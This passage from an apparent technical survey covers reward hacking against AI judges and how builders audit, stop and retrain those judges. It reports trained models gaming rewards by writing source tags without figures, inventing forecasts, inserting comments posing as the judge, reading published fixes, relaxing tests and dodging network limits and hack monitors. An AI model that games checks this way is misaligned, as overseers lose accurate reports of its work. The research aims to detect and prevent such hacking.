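where $A_{\text{anchor}}$ is its agreement with the ten anchored labels, $A_{\text{pool}}$ its agreement with the majority of detectors on unlabelled outputs, and $C$ its size. Because the formula multiplies the two kinds of agreement, a combination that does very badly on one can't make up for it with the other. The loop also discards any combination that has no opinion on the anchored items, or that gives every output the same verdict.

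#### How much of the gain it kept

Zhang and colleagues compared Double Ratchet with the same skill loop using the best available grader, which checked for correct results on Python problems and database queries and scored analyst reports against a rubric. Double Ratchet achieved 106% of that loop's gain on Python, 110% on database queries and 88% on reports. The differences on Python and database queries were within the noise of three seeds.

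These percentages probably overstate the method's performance a little. They compare each loop's best score on the locked tasks from 100 rounds, and scores varied by about five points from round to round. Choosing the best round adds some luck to both gains, which pushes their ratio towards 100%. The skill loop also used the locked set to decide when to undo a change, so that set was partly an acceptance test for the skills, though the loop rarely undid changes.

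The retained gain is also a poor measure of the metric's quality. On database queries, the metric agreed with the true results only 50% of the time, yet the skills improved as much as with the true grader. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the concrete error messages that came with failed attempts, which helped the language model write better skills even when the metric was unreliable.

#### Gamed tags and a judge that needed correcting

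In the report task, each figure needed a tag identifying its source, and the rubric counted the tags. In the first runs, the rubric score rose by 0.26, partly because the agent had learned to write the tag in place of the figure. In the best rounds, about 30% of tags had no figure beside them. The agent also invented confident forecasts to satisfy a criterion about style.

The problem showed up when an outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each new report with the report from before the skills evolved. It judged each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts matched. It picked the older report in 88% of the pairs with a clear verdict. The researchers then added a detector that flagged any tag with a known numerical value but no number nearby, and they rewrote the feedback hints to call for both the tag and the number. In new runs, the share of tags without values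 fell to about 1%, and the rubric score rose to 0.85.

The outside judge still preferred the older reports. Its explanations complained about the tags themselves, which the task required. The researchers therefore told the judge about the required format, while instructing it to keep penalising missing values and invented figures, and had it compare the same pairs again:

| Share of decided pairs won by the new reports | Original judge instructions | Corrected instructions |
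|---|---|---|
| Before the detector | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the detector | 12.6% | 77.0% |

Under the corrected instructions, the repair raised the win rate from 51.5% to 77.0%. Correcting the judge raised it more, by 39 points for the old runs and 64 for the new ones. The correction is reasonable, since a judge that penalizes the required format can't measure the quality of the report. But the researchers wrote it after seeing an unfavourable result, and they had no human ratings to confirm the new verdicts. The judge was also a Claude model, like the agent. The fall in empty tags from 30% to 1% is firmer evidence that the repair worked, because it doesn't depend on a judge.

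#### A metric that passed almost everything

To find out which safeguards mattered, the researchers removed them separately. Without the rules that admit and retire detectors, the metric remained about as good. The anchor rules reject combinations that give no verdict on the anchored items or the same verdict on every output. Without these rules, the metric collapsed in all three runs on the report task, because the loop settled on a detector that almost never fired and gave that detector a perfect score. The resulting metric passed 94% to 100% of the agent's practice attempts, compared with 75% to 83% for the normal version.

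The agent scored as well with the collapsed metric as with the normal one, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the benefits of unfiltered practice. Someone who monitored only the agent's scores would therefore not have noticed that the metric could no longer detect bad work.

The detectors are most useful when failures are easy to check. In an early version of the database task, most failures were queries that did not run, and the metric agreed with the true results 85% of the time. After the researchers gave the agent better information about the database, most of the remaining failures were queries that ran but returned wrong values, and agreement fell to 50%. A model that improves during training may likewise stop making the errors that its metric can detect.

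Double Ratchet has not been tested as a reward for training weights, where the pressure to exploit a metric may be much greater. Its final metrics contained only one to three defect detectors, so an output that avoids those defects passes however poor it is otherwise. The metrics would also give every passing answer the same reward, so a model trained with GRPO could not learn to prefer the better of two passing answers.

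## Checking the judge during training

A judge that passes its tests before training can still fail later, because the model may learn new tricks during training. The model's remaining errors can also become harder to detect, as happened in Double Ratchet once the agent stopped writing database queries that crashed. Builders therefore need to keep measuring the judge's accuracy on the model's current outputs.

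### A routine for each round

Zhou's hidden answer key was a simple check of this kind. A builder with any trusted source of labels can do something similar after every round:

1. Draw fresh outputs from the current model at the training temperature, one per question, on questions that the loop doesn't train on.
2. Score them with the training judge, using the same prompt and parser as in training.
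3. Label a sample of them with an answer key, executable tests or people who can't see the judge's verdicts.
4. Calculate the model's accuracy, the judge's false-positive rate and discrimination, and the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted.
5. Save the checkpoint with these results, and read some of the highest-scoring outputs.

The judge's verdicts are usually much cheaper than human labels, so a builder can measure the acceptance rate $q$ on thousands of outputs and have people label, say, 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. If a share $e_A$ of the accepted outputs and a share $e_R$ of the rejected ones turn out to be wrong, then

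$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{q\,e_A}{q\,e_A+(1-q)\,e_R}.$$

With $q = 0.71$, $e_A = 0.73$ and $e_R = 0.97$, this gives 0.65. Pooling the 200 labels would give 73/170, or 0.43, because the sample contains too many rejected outputs.

The judge's false-positive rate can rise even when the model isn't exploiting the judge. Suppose the model makes 100 errors, 60 clumsy and 40 subtle, and the judge accepts 10% of the clumsy ones and 50% of the subtle ones, for a false-positive rate of 26%. If training removes 50 of the clumsy errors, the judge accepts 21 of the remaining 50, or 42%. No answer has become more convincing, and the number of accepted errors has fallen from 26 to 21. Step 4 therefore includes the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted.

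### How many labels to collect

Only wrong answers provide information about the false-positive rate. If a builder labels $n$ wrong answers in each of two rounds, and the judge accepts shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 is 0.035 with 200 wrong answers per round and 0.079 with 40, so the rise is 2.8 standard errors in the first case and only 1.3 in the second.

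To get 200 wrong answers from a random sample, a builder needs about 250 outputs if the model is right 20% of the time, 1,000 if it is right 80% of the time, and 4,000 if it is right 95% of the time. Answers to the same question also tend to be right or wrong together. With four answers per question and a correlation of 0.5 between them, 200 answers provide as much information as 80 independent ones.

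Suppose the builder raises an alarm whenever the measured rate is at least two standard errors above its starting value, and the true rate has risen from 0.10 to 0.20 and stays there:

| Wrong answers labelled per round | Chance of an alarm in one round | Average number of rounds until two alarms in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 3 |
| 40 | 23% | 23 |

If the judge hasn't changed for the worse, chance alone triggers this alarm in about 2.3% of rounds. Over 20 rounds, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 37%. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces that probability to about 1%, which seems worth the delay if each round has 200 wrong answers but not if it has 40. These figures treat the rounds as independent, which they aren't, because every comparison uses the same starting measurement. It's therefore worth using as large a sample as possible for that measurement.

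### Signs of hacking and how they mislead

The clearest sign of reward hacking is a training score that rises while the audit score stays flat or falls. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues studied this pattern by giving a judge a known weakness. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction-following or health questions. Its reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They used the ordinary judge's score, without the bonus, as a proxy for true quality.

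The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the point where the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs, which ranged from step 68 to step 478. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset, so a builder who audited every 100 steps could miss most of the transition. Deng and colleagues found that onset varies even between repeats of the same run, so a previous run isn't a safe guide to when to audit.

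An audit score can also stay flat because the audit is too small to detect an improvement or its questions are too hard for the model. A rising score can mislead if the audit evaluator rewards the same tricks as the training judge. In Wang's experiment, one model learned to praise its own answers, and its score on a test of instruction following fell to 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the other 8.5, so a builder who audited with Arena-Hard alone would have preferred the self-praising model.

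An audit can also miss damage because it measures the same things as the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in training on medical and science questions, gains from weak judges did not carry over to a stronger panel of judges from several model families. Even with better judges, the models' answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. An audit that checked only whether answers contained the required points would have shown progress.

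Hacking doesn't always make the training score climb. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a report on training models to do machine-learning engineering, describes early runs in which the reward levelled off at a very low value. The models had learned to shuffle the sample submission file and hand it in, which earned a little reward on tasks too hard for them to solve properly.

Changes in length are easy to track but hard to interpret. Zhou's inflated runs produced longer outputs with one model and shorter ones with another. Length can also grow because the model is doing more useful work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that benchmark scores generally rose along with the number of tokens Xiaomi's large language models used during training.

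A drop in variety is similarly ambiguous. If the model used to give four different answers to a question and now gives the same one every time, it may have learned the correct answer or merely one that the judge scores highly. Measured variety can also stay high while the model exploits the judge, for example if it adds the same sentence of self-praise to thousands of otherwise different essays. Counting phrases that have become much more common since the first round would detect this more reliably.

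Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs and tries to find when hacking began. It compares early and late outputs, forms a hypothesis about the trick, and then narrows down when the trick first appeared. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average over the six hacked runs. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, and a general coding agent dated the start of hacking 180 steps too early in one run. The comparison didn't include healthy runs, so it doesn't measure how often such an agent would raise a false alarm.

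### When to stop

The calculations above suggest pausing training when two audits in a row show both a false-positive rate at least two standard errors above its starting value and no clear gain in audited quality. The second condition keeps the loop from stopping just because the model has fixed its easy errors. A builder should also pause if audited quality clearly falls, whatever the false-positive rate. After either pause, the builder can go back to the last checkpoint that passed and read the outputs produced since then.

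The fitted reinforcement-learning formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a rough idea of what bad timing costs. In that formula, the gain in true quality peaks at a distance $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ from the starting model. A run that stops at $x$ times this distance keeps a share $x(1-\ln x)$ of the peak gain. Without a KL penalty, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so $x$ is also roughly the length of the run relative to the ideal:

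| Length of run relative to the ideal | Share of the peak gain kept |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | about 0% |

Stopping a little too early or too late does little harm, but a run that nobody stops can lose everything it gained. With saved checkpoints, a builder who stopped too early can resume, and one who stopped too late can return to an earlier checkpoint, having lost mainly computing time. The ideal length isn't known in advance, so going back works only if the audit shows which checkpoint was best.

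Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, simulated a rule that stops a run after $k$ consecutive declines in an outside evaluation and keeps the best checkpoint. In their main workload of 200 jobs, about 160 trained against a reward model. They gave 60% of those a quality curve that peaked partway through and then fell, while the rest kept improving. The evaluation took place after every 15% of the planned run:

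| Consecutive declines before stopping | Runs stopped | Share of computing time spent after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 93 | 26.9% |
| 3 | 57 | 32.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 34.6% |

About 96 of the runs were overoptimising, so at least 30 of the stops at $k = 1$ were probably mistakes. With $k = 2$, the rule stopped 99.3% of the overoptimising runs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at 65% of its planned length saved more computing time but cut short 64.5% of the healthy runs. A rule based on the training loss missed more than half of the overoptimising runs.

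The rule almost never triggered with $k = 4$ because the peaks came 55% to 75% of the way through the run, which left time for only about three evaluations afterwards. A cautious rule therefore requires frequent evaluation. With $k = 2$, evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24.1% of the planned computing time, compared with 0.7% when evaluating every 30%.

These numbers depend on how the researchers drew the curves, and they say the main missing evidence is tests on real training records. When they raised the standard deviation of the evaluation noise to 0.12, the rule missed 30% of overoptimising runs and stopped 14% of healthy ones. If a run has levelled off and only independent noise moves its scores, three successive evaluations come out in descending order one time in six. Stopping such a run does little harm, but the same noise can make the rule stop a run that is still slowly improving.

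*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also provides some evidence from real training. Early stopping guided by a hacking detector gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model a higher win rate than either an ordinary run without it or a run with a KL penalty did, though GPT-4 was the evaluator.

### A frozen judge with a trained critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured a frozen judge's accuracy throughout training and tested a way to maintain it. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge solved about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers used an answer key only for measurement, except in one comparison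 run.

In the baseline, the judge read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of the eight votes that called it correct. In the debate version, the same trained model also played a critic:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. In its second role, it reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The frozen judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
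4. If the solver receives a reward of $r$, the critic receives $1-r$, apart from penalties for format and length. Training on both rewards updates the shared weights.

The judge's weights never change, but the arguments it receives change as the critic learns. Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. It is closely related to discrimination:

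$$\mathrm{MCC}=\text{discrimination}\times\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{q(1-q)}},$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $q$ the judge's acceptance rate. A discrimination of 0.30, for example, gives an MCC of 0.26 when $a = 0.20$ and $q = 0.71$. MCC can therefore change when only the model's accuracy has changed. This effect was probably small here. For a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, MCC is 0.77 when the model is right 65% of the time and 0.76 when it is right 75% of the time.

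| Reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | The reward rose while MCC and accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | MCC and accuracy held up much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy stayed roughly level |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points at the peak. A builder without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps the model near its peak is more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right time.

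In the baseline runs, the solver learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of outputs by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A builder could watch for this without labels, but with a weaker judge the evaluations also shrank in the debate runs, where accuracy held up better.

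The gap between training reward and reward on held-out problems, another usual warning sign, was much smaller with the judge than with the answer key. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, learning to convince the judge again generalised better than learning to solve the problems. They attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A builder who checks for overfitting by comparing training and held-out judge scores would therefore see little sign of a problem in the hacked run.

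When debate had no word limit, the critic wrote long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for length, and it won on almost all questions. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it stopped doing so because the reward favoured attacking everything. When the team weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and errors. Adding a rebuttal from the solver nearly restored the accuracy seen with the stronger judge, although rebuttals had made no difference with that judge.

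Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. When the judge chose between two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell further.

The size of the benefit is less certain than the statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this figure treats several answers to one question as independent. They pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs with differing settings. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Slower training may therefore explain some of the stability, although the higher peak suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. Mathematics also has definite errors for a critic to point out, which essays and advice often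 lack.

### What developers disclose

Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2.6 describes monitoring at the scale of a commercial model. Each training step used about 25,000 task attempts, mostly in coding. In early experiments, the model looked for published solutions instead of working them out. When asked to fix a bug in an old version of the testing tool pytest, for example, it installed a newer version and read the fix.

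Before training, Xiaomi removed leftover files that could contain solutions and restricted network access. A separate "hack agent" then searched for ways to cheat and found many that the company hadn't seen in training. Xiaomi closed them and reran the agent until it found no successful exploit in any environment. To check its tests, Xiaomi also had an agent attempt each coding task four times. An auditing agent then assessed each solution itself and flagged those that passed the tests but looked wrong, or failed but looked right.

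During training, the company audited the model's attempts offline and used the findings to fix the environments. For many coding tasks, a grading model also compared each group of attempts and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer. The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout.

That figure is useful for spotting sudden changes, but it can't show how much hacking took place. If a share $h$ of attempts are hacks, and the detector flags a share $s$ of them and a share $f$ of honest attempts, it reports

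$$hs+(1-h)f.$$

*MiMo-V2.6* does not give the detector's accuracy, so a reported rate of 2% could mean that 2% of attempts were hacks and the detector found them all, or that 10% were hacks and it found a fifth of them. The 2% could also consist entirely of false alarms.

The grader's definition of a hack was narrow as well. Xiaomi's separate audits found that models trained without the grader increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed checks and changed settings to pass the tests, none of which requires a leaked answer. The grader's verdicts also affected the reward, so training favoured hacks the grader couldn't recognise over those it could. The company would see a low, steady rate of detected hacks whether the model had stopped hacking or had learned to avoid detection.

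Outsiders would learn more if developers reported two further numbers. The first is the share of known hacks, planted among ordinary attempts, that the detector finds. The second is the share of hacks that people find in a random sample of attempts the detector passed. If they find none in a sample of 300, the true rate among passed attempts is probably below 1%, since the 95% upper limit is about $3/n$ for a sample of $n$ attempts with no hacks.

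Other disclosures in 2026 use different definitions. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with summarisation tools. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. These rates cover one kind of behaviour, so they don't show that Claude hacked less often than MiMo. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also covers reward hacking. *Frontis-MA1* describes a language model that checks code for hacks before it runs and gives a reward of −0.5 when it finds one, but doesn't report how often it found hacks.

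### How an audit wears out

An audit becomes less reliable when a builder uses its results to make decisions. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 50%, and the builder tests them on 300 questions. The standard error is 2.9 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 4.4 points, too high. Using the same questions for all ten reduces this inflation, because much of the luck is common to every checkpoint. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, it falls to about 2 points.

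Even careful studies select a run's peak and measure its accuracy on the same data. Kenton and colleagues used the validation problems for both, so their peak accuracies are probably a little too high. They could have avoided this by selecting each peak on one half of the problems and measuring it on the other.

The problem grows when each result influences what the builder tries next, because the training setup gradually adapts to accidental features of the audit questions. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Their procedure compares results on the training data and the holdout. If the two roughly agree, the analyst sees only the training result. Otherwise, the analyst sees the holdout result with noise added. The analyst learns less about the holdout from each look, so the holdout stays valid for many more uses. In *The Ladder* (2015),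 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a related rule for competitions, under which the leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. A simple version for a training loop is to tell the people who run it only whether a checkpoint passed.

These methods protect the questions but not the judge, since a trick that fools the judge can work on fresh questions too. Choosing among ten checkpoints selects for the judge's errors much less strongly than thousands of training updates would, but the effect accumulates if a builder does it in every round.

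The pressure to mislead the monitor is much stronger once its verdicts enter the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes coding models trained with a language model that monitored for hacks. In unmonitored runs, 5% of the hacks included an explanation after the code, compared with 29% in monitored runs. The share with printed messages labelling the test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features were associated with more mistakes by the monitor. Training with realistic monitors also produced worse models than the monitors' accuracy before training had predicted.

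A builder can keep the trusted questions useful for longer by dividing them into three sets, one for routine monitoring, one for choosing checkpoints and one for a single final test. If labels are inexpensive, replacing the monitoring questions every round is even better. The final test should also use a different kind of evaluator, such as people or executable tests if a language model did the monitoring.

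## When and how to replace the judge

When an audit shows that the judge no longer detects the model's errors, the builder can return to an earlier checkpoint. Training from there against the same judge will probably lead to the same errors, so the builder needs a better judge to make further progress. The builder must then decide how often to update the judge and what to train it on.

A judge retrained on its own verdicts gets no new information about quality. New information can come from fresh labels, from a different use of old labels, or from pairs of outputs where one should be better because of how the loop produced it.

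### Four schedules

| Schedule | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | Scores from all rounds stay comparable | The judge's errors remain, and it may become less accurate as the outputs change |
| Freeze within a round, retrain between rounds | The objective stays constant during a round, and the judge learns about recent outputs | Each round needs new training data and breaks the series of scores |
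| Update slowly during training | The judge can correct an error before the model has exploited it for long | The objective keeps shifting, and scores from different steps aren't strictly comparable |
| Train jointly at every step | The judge adapts as fast as the model | The judge can learn to approve whatever the model writes |

The evidence for slow updates comes mainly from Sarr's toy experiment, in which a slowly updated judge beat both a frozen judge and a fully co-trained one. Most of the evidence from language models is about retraining the judge between rounds.

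### Fresh labels every round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this schedule with a reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. The trained model had 410 million parameters and the judges had 70 million. Each of the four rounds went like this:

1. The current model writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The large "gold" reward model labels the better answer in each pair.
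3. A new judge learns from the labels, always starting from the same pretrained network.
4. The judge stays frozen while the language model trains against it for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the judge's scores were closer to the gold scores. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth under every variant tested.

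Wolf and colleagues compared several ways to carry information from one round to the next:

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the new judge | The latest labels, an equal sample from every round, or all labels so far | Using all labels worked best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| Reward | The latest judge, the mean or minimum of all judges so far, or one judge with averaged weights | The 70-million-parameter judges showed little difference. With 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum came close to the best method |
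| Starting point for the language model | The original model, the latest model, or a point between the previous round's start and end | The original model was the most robust choice |

Keeping all the labels also gave the judge 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. In OpenAI's earlier overoptimisation experiments, judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so part of the improvement may come from having enough labels. Fresh outputs helped too, because a judge trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than the first-round judge, which had the same number.

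A useful further test would be to train a judge on 4,000 comparisons of the original model's outputs. If it did as well as the judge trained on labels from all four rounds, a builder could collect all the labels at the start and skip the retraining.

#### Restarting the language model

Restarting from the original model discards everything the language model learned in the previous round, including tricks as well as useful behavior. Progress carries over only through the labels, and therefore through the judge.

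Models that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, and their outputs became less varied. Starting from a point between two earlier models led to steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly still did not recover.

Wolf and colleagues also considered whether repeated retraining must eventually stop changing the judge. It would stop at a judge that is already the best fit to the outputs of a model optimised against it. A theorem guarantees convergence to such a judge if, among other conditions, small changes to the judge cause only small changes in the outputs. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition, because a slight change in the reward can lead to a very different model. Even a stable judge could be wrong about some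 outputs, because it is only the best available fit.

### Reusing old labels

Fresh labels are expensive when people supply them. The method of Ackermann and colleagues keeps the original labels and changes how much each comparison counts:

1. Train a judge on labelled pairs of the original model's outputs, then train the language model against it until progress levels off.
2. For each stored pair, calculate how likely the original model and the current model are to write the two outputs.
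3. Give more weight to pairs that the current model is relatively likely to write.
4. Retrain the judge on the weighted pairs.
5. Continue training the current model against the new judge, and measure the KL penalty from the current model instead of the original one.

The loop can repeat steps 2 to 5. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_t$ the current one, the weight of a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ is

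$$w=\frac{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Suppose there are only three stored pairs:

| Pair | Change in probability of preferred answer | Change in probability of rejected answer | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 times | 2 times | 4 | 76% |
| B | unchanged | unchanged | 1 | 19% |
| C | 0.5 times | 0.5 times | 0.25 | 5% |

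Pair A now accounts for most of the training signal. The formula for weighted rubric criteria, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, also gives the effective sample size, which is 1.6 pairs here. If the changes for A and C were factors of 10 and 0.1 instead, the weights would be 100, 1 and 0.01, and the effective sample size would fall to 1.02, so the judge would learn almost entirely from one pair.

#### Why the weights become unstable

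The problem grows quickly as the model moves away from the original. If the logarithms of the probability ratios are normally distributed and the KL divergence from the original is $K$, the effective share of the data is about $e^{-4K}$. The experiments used 278,496 comparisons, which would be equivalent to about 5,100 equally weighted ones at $K=1$, 93 at $K=2$, and fewer than two at $K=3$. The trained models reached KL divergences in the tens.

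The method's theoretical guarantee weakens for the same reason. Its bound on the judge's excess error is proportional to the largest weight and shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a largest weight of 100 would take about 10,000 times as much data.

Ackermann and colleagues controlled this by capping the ratio behind each weight at 10 and raising the result to the power 0.001. These settings limit each weight to at most 1.0023, and a weight falls to 0.9 only if the current model is about $10^{46}$ times less likely than the original to write the pair. Most comparisons therefore had nearly equal weight when the judge was retrained.

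The ablations did not include a judge retrained with exactly equal weights, so it is hard to credit the gains to the weighting. Four exponents gave win rates of 74.4%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% in single runs, with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. Some of the gain may come from replacing the judge with a newly trained network that makes slightly different errors, and much of it seems to come from moving the reference point of the KL penalty.

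The method still looks useful in practice. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a win rate of 89.6% in summarisation, compared with 80.5% under ordinary training. The gain on chatbot prompts was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5%. Retraining the judge twice increased one run's total computing time by 19%. In a longer run, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three rounds to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

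Retraining the judge more often gave worse results. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the cause is a separate network in their algorithm, which predicts the reward and has to start learning again whenever the judge changes. GRPO has no such network, so retraining the judge often may cause fewer problems with it.

Weighting also can't supply missing examples. If the model has learned to praise its own answers and none of the stored pairs contains self-praise, reweighting those pairs won't teach the judge to ignore it, so the builder needs new labels.

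#### Continuing from the current model

Ackermann and colleagues kept training the current model after each change of judge, an approach that had failed for Wolf and colleagues. A likely reason for the difference is that Wolf's models had already overoptimised under a very weak KL penalty, whereas Ackermann's summarisation models stopped at much lower KL divergence. Continuing seems reasonable if the latest checkpoint passed its audit. Otherwise, the builder should return to an earlier checkpoint or the original model.

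### A judge trained on pairs from the loop

*J-Zero* (August 2026) describes a loop that updates its judge without new human labels. A language model acts as both a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them, with separate weights for each role. The judge starts as a published reward model with 8 billion parameters, so the system begins with information about human preferences.

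In each round, the challenger trains for 5 steps to write questions on which the solver scores badly. The solver then trains for 15 steps to score well on questions where its answers' scores vary widely. The judge stays frozen through both stages, then trains for 8 steps on pairs of answers. The paper calls this co-evolution, but it is an example of retraining the judge between rounds.

The judge's training pairs come in equal numbers from two sources:

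- The solver and the challenger answer the same question. The solver's answer counts as better, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- The challenger breaks a question into smaller tasks, the solver does each of them, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

The judge $J$ then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(J(x,y^+)-J(x,y^-)\big)\right],$$

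where $y^+$ is the answer that counts as better and $y^-$ is the other. If the judge already scores the better answer one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the better answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the push to change the scores is 2.7 times as strong. The judge's own opinion never decides the label, which avoids the most direct form of self-confirmation.

The labels can still be wrong. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the pairs, it preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's in 87.9% of decided cases in the first round and about 66% later. It preferred the combined answer in 21.1% of cases in the first round, more than 50% in the fourth, and 70% to 80% later. If Claude's verdicts were right, about 55% of the judge's first-round labels were correct, barely better than chance.

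#### What updating the judge added

The main runs used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and lasted ten rounds. The average scores on two groups of benchmarks were:

| | Before training | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable answers | 44.91 | 52.72 | 54.38 |
| Open-ended tasks | 9.58 | 16.37 | 20.81 |

The model trained with the frozen judge kept pace with the one trained with an updated judge for the first three rounds, then levelled off. It still achieved 82% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Updating the judge would have added little in a loop of two or three rounds.

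*J-Zero* attributes the split after round three to the solver reaching the frozen judge's limit. But round four was also when most of the combined answers became better than the single attempts, so the labels the updated judge received from these comparisons became mostly correct. Both explanations could be true. Measuring how well the frozen judge distinguished good answers from bad ones in each round would help separate them.

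The updated judge scored higher on a reward-model benchmark because it improved on hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on these pairs and fell from 97.4% to 96.7% on easy ones. A judge whose verdicts depend less on style should be harder to exploit.

Updating a smaller judge, with 3 billion parameters, added 0.56 points on checkable tasks and 2.75 on open-ended ones. When both judges were frozen, the smaller one beat the larger by 3.21 points on open-ended tasks, so the choice of starting judge mattered about as much there as updating it. The paper gives one score per condition, so some of these differences may be noise.

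### Whether benchmark judges can settle the question

The advantage of updating was largest where language models did the scoring. Qwen3.6-27B judged two of the open-ended tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, and Gemma 4 31B judged the two creative-writing tests. About two-thirds of the total open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, where a Qwen judge compared answers from a Qwen model.

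The checkable tasks mostly had answer keys or rules that a program could apply, with Qwen3.6-27B as a second check on the mathematical answers. The updated judge's advantage was 1.66 points on these tasks and 4.44 on open-ended ones. Open-ended tasks may benefit more from a better judge, or the updated judge may have taught the model a style that other language models rate highly. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

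Joint training raises the same difficulty. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the same updates to train one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to both write and judge answers. The model writes four answers to a question and compares each of the six possible pairs four times. An answer's reward is its share of wins, adjusted for length. The reward for each verdict is +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it doesn't.

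The ranking comes from the judge's own verdicts, so the judge's reward measures consistency. If a judge always picked the more confident answer, its verdicts would always match the ranking and all get the same reward, so GRPO would not change the judge. Training can therefore remove erratic verdicts but not a consistent bias.

*SERL* raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 52.4% to 59.9% after a few dozen steps, compared with 54.7% for Meta-Rewarding. For stories and summaries, GPT-4o compared each pair of outputs in both orders. Ou and colleagues also tested *SERL* against a method that uses the current model as judge without rewarding its consistency, and *SERL*'s win rate was 55.2% in summarisation and 50.5%, close to a tie, in open writing.

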